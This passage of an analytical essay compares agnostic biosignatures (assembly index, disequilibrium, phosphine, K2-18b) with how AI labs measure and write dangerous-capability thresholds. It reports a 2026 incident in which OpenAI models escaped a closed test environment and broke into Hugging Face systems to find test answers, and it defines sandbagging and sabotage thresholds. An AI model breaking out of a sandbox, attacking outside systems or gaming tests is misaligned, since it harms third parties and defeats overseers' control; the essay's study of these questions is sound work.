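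Finally, they tested mixtures. The samples from living things included bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The others included coal, granite, burnt yeast and the products of laboratory experiments that imitate chemistry before life. NASA also supplied samples without saying what they were. One came from the Murchison meteorite, and the people who chose it expected it to produce a false positive because it is so rich in organic compounds, but it did not. Another contained biological material about 14 million years old, which the test correctly attributed to life.

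Only samples produced by life gave readings above about 15. Some whisky and a sample of bay sediment scored lower, so the test gave false negatives. The paper explains that organisms also make many simple molecules, such as carbon dioxide. Its later statement that the method avoids false negatives can't be right.

The result is impressive because the blind samples could easily have exposed a bad method. The cut-off also wasn't simply fitted to the new data, since Johnson, Graham and colleagues had already told a National Academies committee of an apparent threshold around 15 in *Agnostic Approaches to Life Detection*, citing a 2017 paper by Marshall's group. But the experiment covered few mixtures, nearly all from Earth, and its mass spectrometer had a much higher resolution than those planned for space missions.

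### Minerals, file compression and larger samples

In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) looked for lifeless things with a high assembly index. They considered clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms that are thought to form in water before becoming part of a mineral crystal. The most complex cluster they found, in a rare mineral called ilmajokite, has an index of 18 or 21, depending on how one calculates it. Ilmajokite forms in igneous rock without help from organisms.

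There are two results because Cronin's group has published two methods. The method behind the cut-off of 15 counts the first bond as a step and doesn't always find the shortest route. The exact method usually gives a lower number. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the cut-off would be 13 or 14 with the exact method, but ilmajokite's cluster exceeds that too.

Tryptophan shows why small differences in the index matter. The older method gives it an index of 12 and the exact method gives 11, but *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) gives 14 and lists it among the most complex molecules known to form without life. If 14 is right, such molecules come within a step or two of the cut-off.

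Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold* that Hazen's group had calculated the indices but measured none, and that the clusters are probably too unstable to measure. They also said that the theory predicts only that a threshold exists. The figure of 15 came from experiments on molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, so minerals would need their own threshold. Hazen's group answered in *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required'* (2024) that the right value, and whether it is the same for organic and inorganic molecules, are still open questions.

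Walker and colleagues are right that different chemistries may need different thresholds, but this makes the index harder to use on life with an unfamiliar chemistry. Researchers found the threshold of 15 by comparing samples from living and lifeless sources, and for an alien chemistry they would have no living samples. They could still measure how complex its lifeless products become and treat anything well above that level as suspicious, but they would first have to study that chemistry thoroughly.

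The threshold also depends on sample size, because complex molecules are more likely to form by chance in a larger sample. In *The Physics of Causation* (2026), Cronin and Walker put the limit for lifeless chemistry at about 13 in dilute laboratory samples, and predict about 16 for an experiment with 1,000 moles of material. A mission team would therefore have to work out a threshold for its own sample and instrument.

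Other critics say the index is not new. File-compression programs such as ZIP also look for repeated pieces and store each only once. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) applied several simple compression methods to data from the 2021 experiment. One of the simplest methods had a correlation of 0.9 with the assembly index across 18 mixtures, and the paper reports that such methods separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the index did.

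Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, answer with examples in which the assembly index and the compression measures disagree, which shows that they are different. They also describe a chain molecule whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short computer program can produce those digits, so the chain has a low Kolmogorov complexity. But a lifeless pond has no computer to run the program, and chemistry would have to join the units step by step. The chain's assembly index is high, as it should be if the index is meant to show how hard a molecule is to make.

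This is a good argument against Kolmogorov complexity as a biosignature, but not against the claim that ordinary compression sorts the same samples just as well. Kempes and colleagues expect the assembly index to make fewer mistakes, but this still needs to be tested. Applying both methods to a large new set of blind samples would settle the matter. If they did equally well, the index would be less original than its inventors believe, but complexity would still be a useful sign of life.

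In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the assembly index with two older complexity scores, Bertz and Böttcher. They first used index values between 15 and 20 to divide a database of natural products into two groups, then tried to reproduce this division with the older scores, which gave false positive rates between 17% and 32%. But this test assumes that the assembly index divides the molecules correctly, so it can't show that the index is better at detecting life.

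Many spacecraft will carry simpler mass spectrometers that can't isolate and break up one molecule at a time. Rutter and colleagues' main contribution is a machine-learning program that estimates the index from this simpler data, trained using a library of 32,603 known molecules. Its error was a third of the best simple formula's. It tended to underestimate the index for the most complex molecules, which makes false positives less likely. With simulated data, the error nearly doubled when they trained the program at one instrument setting and tested it at another. The training data also came from compounds that chemists on Earth have catalogued.

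### Cleland's objection

Cleland (2022) argues in *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures* that these measures are as Earth-centred as a definition of life, again because researchers have only one example of life, and that the word "agnostic" hides this. Cleland expects that such tests will most likely classify unfamiliar life as lifeless.

Familiar categories have misled scientists before. Astronomers recorded Uranus as a star until William Herschel noticed that it was disc-shaped and moved. Herschel took it for a comet because he didn't expect a planet beyond Saturn. Biologists mistook giant viruses for bacteria because they assumed all viruses were tiny.

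According to *Cleland & Grinspoon response to Benner* (2022), the chemist Steven Benner replied to Cleland that we already have more than one example of life to learn from. Synthetic biologists make unfamiliar chemical systems that may reproduce behaviour "that we value in life". This broadens the range of chemistry, but the biologists still choose which behaviour to reproduce, based on what they learned to value from life on Earth.

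The assembly index is a good case for testing the objection. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge assuming that living things consist of molecules. To detect an organism with the index, researchers also have to assume that it makes many identical copies of complicated molecules. In the 2021 experiment, the molecules also had to dissolve in a mixture of water and methanol, and their masses mostly had to fall within a fairly narrow range. Life that used huge numbers of simple molecules could go undetected.

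But Cleland's prediction comes true only if researchers treat a low score as evidence against life, and Marshall and colleagues say they shouldn't. A high score depends much less on Earth's biology. If a probe on Titan found thousands of copies of a molecule with an index of 30, the finding would need explaining even if no organism on Earth made anything like it.

Researchers who look for disequilibrium have to assume less about life, only that organisms use energy and noticeably change their surroundings. This is close to a requirement of physics, although a sparse population under the ice might change an atmosphere too little to notice. But much else is out of equilibrium too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Sunlight and volcanoes keep supplying atmospheres with energy and gas.

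So Cleland is right that no available measure is free of assumptions about life, but some depend on Earth's biology much less than others do. Measures that assume less about life require more knowledge of lifeless processes. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) says that agnostic methods require "exquisite" knowledge of them. A biologist who finds DNA can conclude that something was alive while knowing almost no geology, but someone who finds only a strange mixture of gases needs to know a great deal about how gases form without life.

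In *Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life*, Goyal and Tikhonov (2024) note the view that truly agnostic signatures may not exist, but suggest looking for chemicals arranged in layers, from the most energy-rich to the least. Competing organisms should produce this pattern whatever they are made of. But researchers would still have to assume that the organisms compete for the same resources, and then show that geology hadn't produced the layers.

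### METR's time horizon

The non-profit METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from a few seconds to more than a day. They timed people doing most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When several people succeeded at a task, they took the geometric mean of the times, so two hours and eight hours would give four hours.

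They then had each model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours and β is 1. Its chance on an eight-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, and its chance on a one-hour task is 1 ÷ (1 + ¼), or 80%. A company that needed 80% reliability could therefore trust this model only with tasks of an hour or less. These task lengths are human working times, and the model itself might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

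In early 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (interval 6 to 98 hours). Developers have released much stronger models since.

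The intervals are so wide at the top because METR had few tasks that long, and the models succeeded at many of them. Such tasks can't separate the strongest models well, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 100 kilograms can't distinguish between two people who both exceed it. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random selections from its own tasks and results, so they show how much the estimate depends on which of these tasks were included, but not whether the tasks resemble real work.

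This procedure uses a human baseline in place of a theory of intelligence, much as the 2021 experiment uses life on Earth. Evaluators have to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. METR's data support this assumption within its set of tasks, but it isn't true in general. For example, multiplying two numbers of a million digits each would take a person years, but it takes a computer less than a second.

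The baseline also depends on who is timed. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code on some real tasks from its own software projects. A model that could do a task that takes a contractor eight hours might save a maintainer less than two hours.

The human baseline is easier to defend than the Earth baseline, though, because AI models work in a world that people built, while alien organisms need not resemble ours. Estimating how much labour an AI model could save a criminal requires a comparison with human labour, so human time is the right unit, even if it is a poor measure of intelligence.

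The imaginary hacking system from the discussion of definitions would complete the longest hacking tasks in METR's collection but fail at much shorter tasks of every other kind. No single curve would fit those results well, so its time horizon would be a poor measure of the danger. An assessor could calculate a separate time horizon for hacking, but would first have to decide that hacking was worth measuring.

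### Composite capability indices

Another approach is to combine many tests into one score. The simplest way is to average them, but someone has to choose the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Tests also become useless for comparing models once every model gets nearly full marks.

The research group Epoch AI published an index in 2025, the Epoch Capabilities Index, that deals with the second problem. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In outline:

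expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. We can still compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

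Epoch doesn't need to time anybody, because it works out a test's difficulty from how well models do on it. But people still wrote the questions, decided which answers were correct and chose subjects they thought worth testing. The method also treats capability as a single quantity, which works only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others.

Rutter and colleagues complain that it is hard to know what a Bertz score of 4,000 means compared with one of 400, whereas an assembly index of 40 means twice as many steps as an index of 20. Similarly, an assessor can learn something about the work a model can do from a time horizon of four hours, but can learn from a score of 150 points on the capability index only that the model is ahead of one with 130. The capability index is useful for tracking progress over the years and for noticing a sudden jump, after which evaluators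 should test for particular dangers again.

### Agnostic signatures of intelligence

Two papers from 2026 try to extend the agnostic approach from life to intelligence and technology. DeMarines proposes the study of "noosignatures", traces that minds leave and others can recognise without understanding. For example, the Indus Valley script is plainly the work of people, though nobody has deciphered it. At a large astrobiology conference that year, DeMarines counted 23 sessions on biosignatures and none on intelligence as such.

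DeMarines suggests using the assembly index to measure these traces, from stone tools to writing, and predicts that it will rise over the archaeological record. Other researchers have found that stone tools became markedly more complex during the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago. But DeMarines acknowledges that nobody has applied the assembly index systematically to such objects.

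This may be difficult because the index counts joins, while a toolmaker shapes a flint by knocking pieces off. The theory also relies on identical copies, and no two hand axes are exactly alike. Even if researchers solved these problems, they would need another way to distinguish the work of a mind from a honeycomb, because a high index is supposed to indicate life of any kind.

Likavčan (2026) takes a more philosophical approach in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* and suggests treating technology as one of the many ways living things alter their surroundings, as beavers and corals do. On this view, there may be no firm boundary between signs of life and signs of technology. Likavčan reports no measurements and leaves the question of how intelligence fits in to future research.

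Neither proposal gives AI evaluators anything they can use yet. DeMarines counts the output of language models as a noosignature because the models learned from human writing. That standard doesn't distinguish a weak chatbot from Astra, although only Astra can break into a well-defended network.

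## How a dangerous-capability threshold is written and applied

Companies describe in words the abilities that would worry them, then decide whether each new model has those abilities. They use written descriptions because they can't determine from a time horizon or an index score when a model needs stronger safeguards. How people read a word like "many" or "hardened" may determine whether a company has to stop developing a model or is free to release it.

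### Can a company stipulate what is dangerous?

Cleland and Chyba distinguished categories that people invented, such as "bachelor", from natural kinds, such as water. "Dangerous capability" looks more like "bachelor", because people choose which abilities count based on what they want to protect. If so, a company can decide what the term means, and no discovery could show that its definition was wrong.

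OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company used to judge Astra, supports this up to a point. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and says it deliberately set a high bar. Whether killing 500 people should also count as severe is a question about OpenAI's priorities that no experiment could settle.

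OpenAI tracks a type of capability most closely if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible route to a harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and something people couldn't already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021. The measurement condition makes this a practical category, unlike water, since a liquid can be water even if it is hard to test. OpenAI puts an ability that might kill thousands, but that nobody can yet test rigorously, on a separate list for research.

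But "poison" is a better comparison than "bachelor". People decide that they care about death and illness, but whether arsenic causes them is a question of fact. OpenAI can likewise stipulate how many deaths count as severe, but the claim that a model with a certain skill will make those deaths more likely is a conjecture about criminals, defenders and machines, and it may be false.

Anthropic revised a conjecture of this kind. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that "many models already" gave such help on a literal reading, but said that this reading didn't match the risks its policy was about. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, according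 to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If danger were purely a matter of stipulation, the old wording couldn't have failed to match those risks. A sceptic will add that the change also spared Anthropic from announcing that its models had crossed the threshold, but the new wording may still be better.

A company can therefore decide which harms matter, but it has to find out which abilities lead to them. Finding that out is still easier than working out what all life has in common, because researchers can learn from a long record of crimes, accidents and epidemics, whereas they have only one example of life to study.

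### The parts of a threshold

Readers need to know six things to apply a threshold: the actor, the task, the target, the amount of help involved, the baseline, and what the company must do once a model reaches the threshold. The table lists these for six thresholds. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's dates from September 2025, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

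| Threshold | Who acts | Task and target | Help | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not stated | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Security controls, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model, with tools | Exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | No human intervention, or only a general goal | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
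| Google DeepMind, cyber | People using the model | High-impact attacks; no target stated | "Sufficient uplift" from the model | The same people without generative AI | Stronger safety or security measures |
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Significant help from the model | None stated | Filters, access controls and other protections |
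| Anthropic, new types of weapon | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| Anthropic, AI research | Anthropic's models | Replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Not stated | For pace, progress without much help from AI | Security research, detailed logs and outside review |

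Comparing each model with a fixed baseline reveals improvement that builds up over several years. Suppose each year's model gives a novice a 10% better chance of success than the previous year's did. An assessor who compares each model only with the last one will never find much improvement, although the novice's chance almost doubles in seven years. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for new types of weapon, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for its High level in biology. The disadvantage of a fixed baseline is that an assessor will also count help that anyone can now get from a competitor's model.

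The last column can be less strict than it looks. OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it decides what is adequate without needing any outsider to agree. The halt still had real effects. OpenAI held back its largest training run, restarted it on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial precautions, including monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

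None of the six thresholds names a test, so none is an operational criterion like Viking's. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The argument has some merit. The Viking team could specify an instrument reading because the instrument was already built, whereas a hacking test can go out of date within months. But a company that chooses its tests late may already have a good idea of which ones its model will pass.

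Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed test as a minimum for every company. A model would need extra safeguards if it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once. Evaluators would register the number of attempts in advance, always use the same software, and allow 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Two models released in April 2026 would have needed extra safeguards under this rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 in the later of two evaluations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, and version 3.4 still has none. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to hold the company to.

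The proposal from Anterola and colleagues has a small flaw, which is that its precaution against relying on one lucky run changes nothing. They would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. The precaution is also unnecessary, because a model that has completed the attack once can evidently do so. Bad luck is the bigger problem, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 60% of such tests.

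### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

A locksmith who could open her neighbour's door but never would has the capability to break in but not the propensity. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. A lock-picking machine would give the locksmith little uplift but a clumsy burglar a lot. The risk to the neighbourhood also depends on how many burglars there are, how good the locks are and what is behind the doors.

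OpenAI's Critical level depends only on a model's capability. Google DeepMind's threshold requires the model to help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". If every hospital and bank repaired its software, a model's hacking skill would stay the same but the expected harm would fall, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other.

Uplift also depends on whom the model helps. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon applies to helping people with basic training, while its threshold for new types applies to helping teams that already include scientists. A model could help novices a lot by explaining what any specialist knows, yet be of little use to specialists.

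Companies have a good reason not to rely on propensity. A model that always refuses to help with an attack may stop refusing after someone finds a clever prompt, or steals the model and retrains it.

Propensity matters more when the potential attacker is the model itself. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Anthropic worries that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It calls this a "capability or usage threshold" because the same model might cross it when helping to train its successors but not when answering customers' questions. A developer can argue that the system is safe because it cannot commit serious sabotage or because it has no tendency to try.

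Sandbagging means doing worse in a test than in real use, and OpenAI's definition of it includes both ability and propensity. It matters for capability thresholds because a model that underperforms on purpose will seem less capable than it is.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues want to compare thresholds that companies have worded differently, so they translate them into expected harm. For one type of attack:

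expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with AI and once without, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack.

Suppose criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. With a model's help they make 3,000 attempts and 4% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $100 million to $120 million. Doubling the success rate alone would have added $20 million, and tripling the number of attempts alone would have added $40 million. The remaining $40 million comes from the two effects together. An assessor who measured only how much the model improved the success rate would therefore miss $80 million of the added harm.

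Success often requires several stages to go well, and its probability is then the product of the probabilities of each stage. Suppose a weapon requires information, which a novice obtains 10% of the time, and laboratory work, which succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of success is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of obtaining the information to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9%. Anterola and colleagues observe that help with information may not raise the chance of success much while the physical stages remain so difficult. The absolute increase is small, but the expected harm is still nine times what it was, which matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands.

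Who can use the model also matters. Anterola and colleagues assign a weight of 1 to public access through the developer's own service and a lower weight to restricted access. Releasing a model for anyone to download could have a weight above 1, because people could remove its safeguards. If restricted access had a weight of 0.1, the model in the example would add $10 million instead of $100 million.

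For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, their calculation gives about $68 billion of added harm a year, compared with total cybercrime damage of about $500 billion. They stress that this is an illustration. Most inputs are their own guesses, and the 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, which is surely too pessimistic. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, so about $18 billion would remain even if AI defences cancelled out all the added harm from those crimes. Restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the full $68 billion below $1 billion.

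They give no total for biological weapons because they consider the evidence too thin. Their method is therefore more useful for identifying what assessors would need to know than for deciding where to set the threshold. Their own minimum test doesn't depend on this method. They justify the test by the fact that no model before 2026 had completed the simulated attack, and they would keep it even if the dollar figures changed.

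### Thresholds based on the pace of AI progress

Companies also fear that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of new dangers. Because this risk doesn't involve a single attack or victim, some thresholds are based on the speed of progress instead.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of self-improvement if it is a better AI research scientist than any human, or if it can produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that would have taken in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months.

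Anthropic's test is whether the pace of progress doubles. In its example, developers normally increase computing power threefold and the efficiency of their methods threefold over some period, so their effective resources grow 9 times. Because these gains multiply, twice the progress in the same period means growth of 81 times (9 × 9). The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so a doubling that came entirely from buying more chips wouldn't count.

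In July 2026 Anthropic changed this threshold to address a case in which AI speeds up research without changing its observed pace. Suppose research is getting harder, and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools make up the whole difference. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the observed pace is the same as before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the steady trend might continue. This makes sense if the fear is runaway acceleration. But people could stop understanding research that AI mostly does even if it moves at the usual speed, and a threshold based on pace would not detect this. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

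It can also be hard to tell what is causing progress. Suppose a company reports a steady rise in its capability index, and a month later its chief executive says AI's help with research was a major reason for recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI could contribute a lot while the overall pace stayed the same. An auditor would want to know how large that contribution was, but under Anthropic's rule the steady rise would keep the company below the threshold whatever its chief executive said.

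To say that progress has doubled, a company again needs a general measure of capability. If a capability index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress has doubled only if each point represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Assessors don't need to define intelligence to build such an index, but they must still decide which tests belong in it.

A threshold that requires a pace to last for months also gives a late warning. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement come too late and that nobody can measure them. It proposes stopping development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the measurement. This threshold would be simpler to check, but METR would need many tasks that take a skilled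 person about two months, and its 2025 collection had few that took even a day.

### A hard case: the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two models were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability.

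OpenAI had rated Sol as High, not Critical. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Sol could find flaws and parts of attacks but hadn't managed complete autonomous attacks in testing. Four days after the disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several people who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the prototype appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

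One of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level is by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical, real-world systems. The incident involved only one break-in, and a site used by AI developers may not be critical in the way that a power grid is. Johnson also pointed out that "all severity levels" might require a model to exploit the worst flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. It was unclear whether the incident had involved any such flaws.

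A model can also meet the threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This fits the incident much better. The models' goal was to solve a test, and they chose the target and strategy themselves. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and wrote that advanced models can find "novel attack paths in real-world systems". Under this wording, it is still unclear whether Hugging Face counted as hardened and which model reached the threshold. OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models, but its thresholds are about what "the model" can do. If the prototype did the difficult parts, Sol's High rating could be correct.

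So the wording doesn't prove that either model was Critical, but it leaves few grounds for denying that the prototype was. At the very least, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out the Critical level for the prototype. On 7 August, OpenAI took stronger precautions with Astra, which had no part in the incident, solely because it couldn't rule out that level. The same day, it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High. It later called Astra its first Critical model, so it had evidently not rated the prototype Critical. It had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

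In 2026 people largely agreed about what the models had done but argued about whether it met the criterion, so a more exact rule would have helped. Such a rule would not have helped in the 1976 dispute over Viking's Labeled Release result, because scientists agreed that the result met the experiment's criterion and argued about what had caused it.

Much of the alarm was about propensity, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. The definition of Critical doesn't cover propensity, so a model that could do the same thing but only ever did it on request would be just as Critical.

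A threshold can be ambiguous even about which safeguards it requires. In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its policy required. Nolan reports that OpenAI considered these protections necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. That condition appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. Both readings are possible, but the critics' is more natural because someone checking whether OpenAI had complied would look at the list.

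After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and isolated its research systems more thoroughly, but it did not change Sol's rating. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework. It might have acted earlier. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. A threshold is of limited use if a company checks models against it only when a scheduled test ends.

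### What the laws require

Lawmakers use computing power mainly to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can add other models. The rule is convenient because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. The imaginary hacking system might be small enough to fall outside all three laws.

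The two state laws define catastrophic risk by harm, which Anterola and colleagues give as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's bar for severe harm is much higher, so an attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition.

California's SB 53 sets no common capability level at which developers must add safeguards. Each large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own framework. This makes the framework's wording legally important and gives the company a reason to keep it vague. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, and it deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

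The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring capability thresholds. Signatories write their own tiers of systemic risk, but they must define them by what a model can do. They may also take into account the model's propensities and estimates of risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. It has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyber attacks and weapons.

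Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face break-in. The likely reason is that the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one.

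## False positives: when something else produces the signal

A model can pass a hacking test because it saw the answers in training, just as the soil under Viking 1 may have passed the Labeled Release test because it contained an oxidant. Any operational criterion carries this risk, because it specifies the required result but not its cause.

### Four possible signs of life

In 1996 a NASA team led by David McKay reported that the Martian meteorite ALH84001 contained carbonate, organic molecules, magnetite crystals like those that some bacteria make, and shapes like very small bacteria. The team conceded that each feature could have another explanation, but thought that life best explained all of them together. Critics then proposed non-living sources for them. For example, heating iron carbonate produces magnetite, and impacts on Mars could have supplied the heat. Similar organic molecules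 have been found in meteorites that nobody associates with life.

Astronomers have long considered oxygen one of the best gases to look for when searching for life on exoplanets, because living things supply nearly all the oxygen in Earth's air. Nobody has yet claimed to find life this way. Oxygen can also build up on a lifeless planet when ultraviolet light splits water vapour into hydrogen and oxygen and the lighter hydrogen escapes into space. Kipping and Wright (2023) explain in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* that astronomers once expected large amounts of such oxygen only outside the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where a planet could have liquid surface water. Astronomers have since identified several processes that could produce it inside that zone.

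Observers can check for some of these processes. For instance, light that makes oxygen by splitting carbon dioxide also leaves carbon monoxide. Finding methane along with the oxygen, as the Galileo spacecraft did at Earth, would be more convincing than finding oxygen alone. But even this pair could come from a lifeless planet with oxygen and a lifeless moon with methane, if a telescope couldn't separate them.

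In 2020 researchers proposed phosphine, a gas made of phosphorus and hydrogen, as a biosignature with "no known abiotic false positives on terrestrial planets", as Kipping (2026) recounts in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*. Soon afterwards, Jane Greaves and colleagues reported traces of it in the atmosphere of Venus, and researchers reviewing known chemistry struggled to explain them without life. By 2024 other researchers had proposed several explanations, including volcanic minerals that release phosphine when they react with water. Some astronomers also argued that the signal came from sulfur dioxide, in which case there might be no phosphine to explain. Phosphine may have had no known false positives mainly because few people had looked for them.

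The most recent case is K2-18b, a planet with about nine times Earth's mass in the habitable zone of a small red star. In 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), or a closely related gas, in its atmosphere. On Earth, DMS comes overwhelmingly from living things, especially marine plankton. The evidence was a pattern in the starlight that passed through the planet's atmosphere during a single crossing in front of its star.

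*Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections. One reanalysis found no significant pattern in the data, and another suggested the detector might have produced the signal. Others found that simple hydrocarbons such as ethane or propyne fit the data as well as DMS. Chemists have also proposed ways for DMS to form from methane and hydrogen sulfide without life.

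Scientists also dispute whether K2-18b has an ocean for plankton to live in (*Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes*, 2026). According to a computer model by Tsai and colleagues, if the planet had both an ocean and DMS, starlight should also produce detectable amounts of acetylene and carbon disulfide, but nobody has detected either.

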